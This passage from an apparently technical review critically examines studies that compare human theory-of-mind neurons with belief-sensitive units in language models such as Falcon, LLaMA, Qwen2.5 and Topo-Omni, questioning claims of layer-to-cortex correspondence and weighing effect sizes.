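- **Outdated information.** In some trials, a physical record such as a photograph was either outdated or still accurate. Only 11 of the 49 neurons also distinguished these cases, and a classifier trained on beliefs scored 50% on them, which is chance.
- **The move itself.** In some stories, Tom watches through a window as the jar moves. The neurons distinguished these true beliefs from false ones with 77% accuracy, so they weren't just responding to the fact that the jar had moved.
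- **The participant's own beliefs.** A separate experiment recorded 112 more neurons while people judged their own beliefs as true or false, including imagined false ones. The classifier for other people's beliefs scored 49% on these.

The neurons also carried some information about what Tom believed. Their activity predicted the kind of item, such as a container or an animal, with 64% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The kind of item is more like the protagonist label in the stories about Noor than the distinction between true and false beliefs is.

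### Are the middle layers like higher cortex?

In their later study of Falcon and LLaMA, Jamali and colleagues compared these neurons to units in language models. They pointed out that units responsive to beliefs were in the middle and high layers and almost absent near the input, much as brain activity related to theory of mind is in high-level areas and minimal in areas such as the visual cortex. They concluded that models and brains had converged on a similar mechanism. That argument needs four premises:

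1. In people, the neurons that distinguish true from false beliefs are in high-level areas, not in areas that process sensory input.
2. In models, the units that do so are in the middle and high layers.
3. The middle and high layers of a model correspond to high-level areas of the brain.
4. The neurons and the units respond to the same thing.

The premise about human neurons is mostly right, but the recordings alone can't establish it because they came from only one part of the brain. Brain imaging covers the rest of the brain. *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, a meta-analysis, finds that thinking about others' beliefs consistently activates the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus, the temporoparietal junction and the front of the temporal lobes. None of these is a primary sensory area. However, a later reconstruction placed the recording electrodes further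 back and further to the side than first estimated, probably near or outside the prefrontal areas identified by imaging.

The premise about the layers is much weaker. The statistical evidence for the peaks in Falcon and LLaMA is weak, and no unit could have responded differently to the two versions of a story at the input, because the question was the same in both. If the versions had differed in the color of an apple instead of in what Ned knew, units that respond to color would have shown the same pattern. The human experiment has a similar limitation because participants heard the same question after both kinds of story.

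Jamali and colleagues also noted that the responsive layers were next to each other, which they likened to the dense connections between brain areas involved in theory of mind. But because each layer adds to the residual stream, a unit that distinguishes two stories at layer 20 usually still does so at layer 21. Almost anything a model represents therefore appears in neighboring layers.

Yang and colleagues failed to find a correspondence between layers and brain areas. Even the studies that support a progression don't clearly match the middle layers to high-level cortex, as the argument requires. Kumar and colleagues found that intermediate layers of BERT best predicted the primary auditory cortex, which is about as far from high-level cortex as any part of the language system.

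The last premise, that neurons and units respond to the same thing, has the least support. The human neurons distinguished outdated beliefs from outdated physical records, but nobody ran a similar test on the units in Falcon and LLaMA. In Qwen2.5-14B, the heads that signal an outdated belief produce much the same signal for an outdated photograph. This suggests that models differ from people in this respect, but it doesn't settle what the units in Falcon and LLaMA respond to, because heads and units are different components.

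The researchers gave the models nearly the same stories that the participants had heard, so they could have compared the two more directly by using each layer's activations to predict the firing of the 212 neurons. They could then have checked whether the middle layers predicted it best, and better than fixed word vectors. Instead, they compared the percentages of responsive neurons and units, which can be similar even if the neurons and units respond to different stories.

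### A model with a map

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model whose units have positions on a flat sheet, like neurons on the surface of the brain. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes text, images and sound, and trained it further so that neighboring units would respond alike while the model kept its abilities. Without any training on brain data, Topo-Omni developed clusters of units that respond most strongly to faces, voices or sentences.

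The researchers used the same kinds of contrast as neuroscientists to look for clusters related to thinking. They measured each cluster's selectivity with d′, which is usually the difference between two average responses divided by their standard deviation. The last column below converts d′ into the chance that a random item of the preferred kind gets a stronger response than a random item of the other kind, assuming the responses to each kind follow a bell curve with the same spread.

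| Preferred items | Compared with | d′ | Stronger response to preferred item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | lists of non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | questions about short stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| False beliefs | false photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The preference for beliefs is highly statistically significant, but the test treated the cluster's 598 units as separate observations. It shows that the preference is consistent across units, but not that it is large. The responses overlap so much that a typical unit in this cluster would be nearly useless for telling a belief story from a photograph story.

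A cluster with low selectivity can still play an important role. The face cluster had a d′ of only 0.36, but suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the model's vision component nearly eliminated the model's ability to identify faces and left other categories largely intact. The researchers report no such test for the belief cluster, so it's unclear whether the model uses it to answer questions about beliefs.

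Topo-Omni can't show whether layers follow the order of the cortex, because its designers stacked the layers by depth on the sheet and placed the language component above the components for vision and sound. A progression from sensory clusters at the bottom to cognitive ones at the top is partly a result of that layout.

### Does a social model predict social brain regions?

Sourati and colleagues tested whether directing a model toward one kind of content makes it match the corresponding part of the brain better. They used either an instruction or further training to make six "experts" from each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The experts were sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. The instruction for the social expert was to focus on things like emotions, intentions and beliefs.

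For each brain region, the researchers ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity inside the region compared with outside it. They then calculated

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

where 3.5 is the average rank expected by chance and a positive value means that experts tend to do best in their own regions. One set of recordings had only five regions, so chance there was 3. Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and recordings, and significant in 12 of them. The social expert's average rank in the social regions was about 2.3 with one method and 2.6 with the other, across the recordings of people listening to stories.

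Choosing favorable settings explains part of the result. The researchers reported each combination at its best setting, and the average displacement was 0.55. When they shuffled the experts' labels and chose the best settings in the same way, the average was still 0.31. The remaining 0.24 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but it is less than half of the reported effect.

The differences in brain score are also tiny. When the researchers used instructions to specialize Llama-3-8B, the expert matched to a region had a brain score there only 0.0004 higher than the other experts' in the largest set of recordings, from 49 people. Accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed. However, control models trained on changes in writing style, such as pirate English, differed from each other much more than the experts did, but they didn't match the expected regions. So the content of the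 specialization seems to matter.

This is modest evidence that language models contain social information related to the brain's social regions. It isn't specific to beliefs, because the researchers defined those regions using studies that mention terms such as "social interaction" and "face" as well as "theory of mind". They also chose the layers separately for each combination of model, method and recordings, so the results don't show which depth in a model best matches the social regions.
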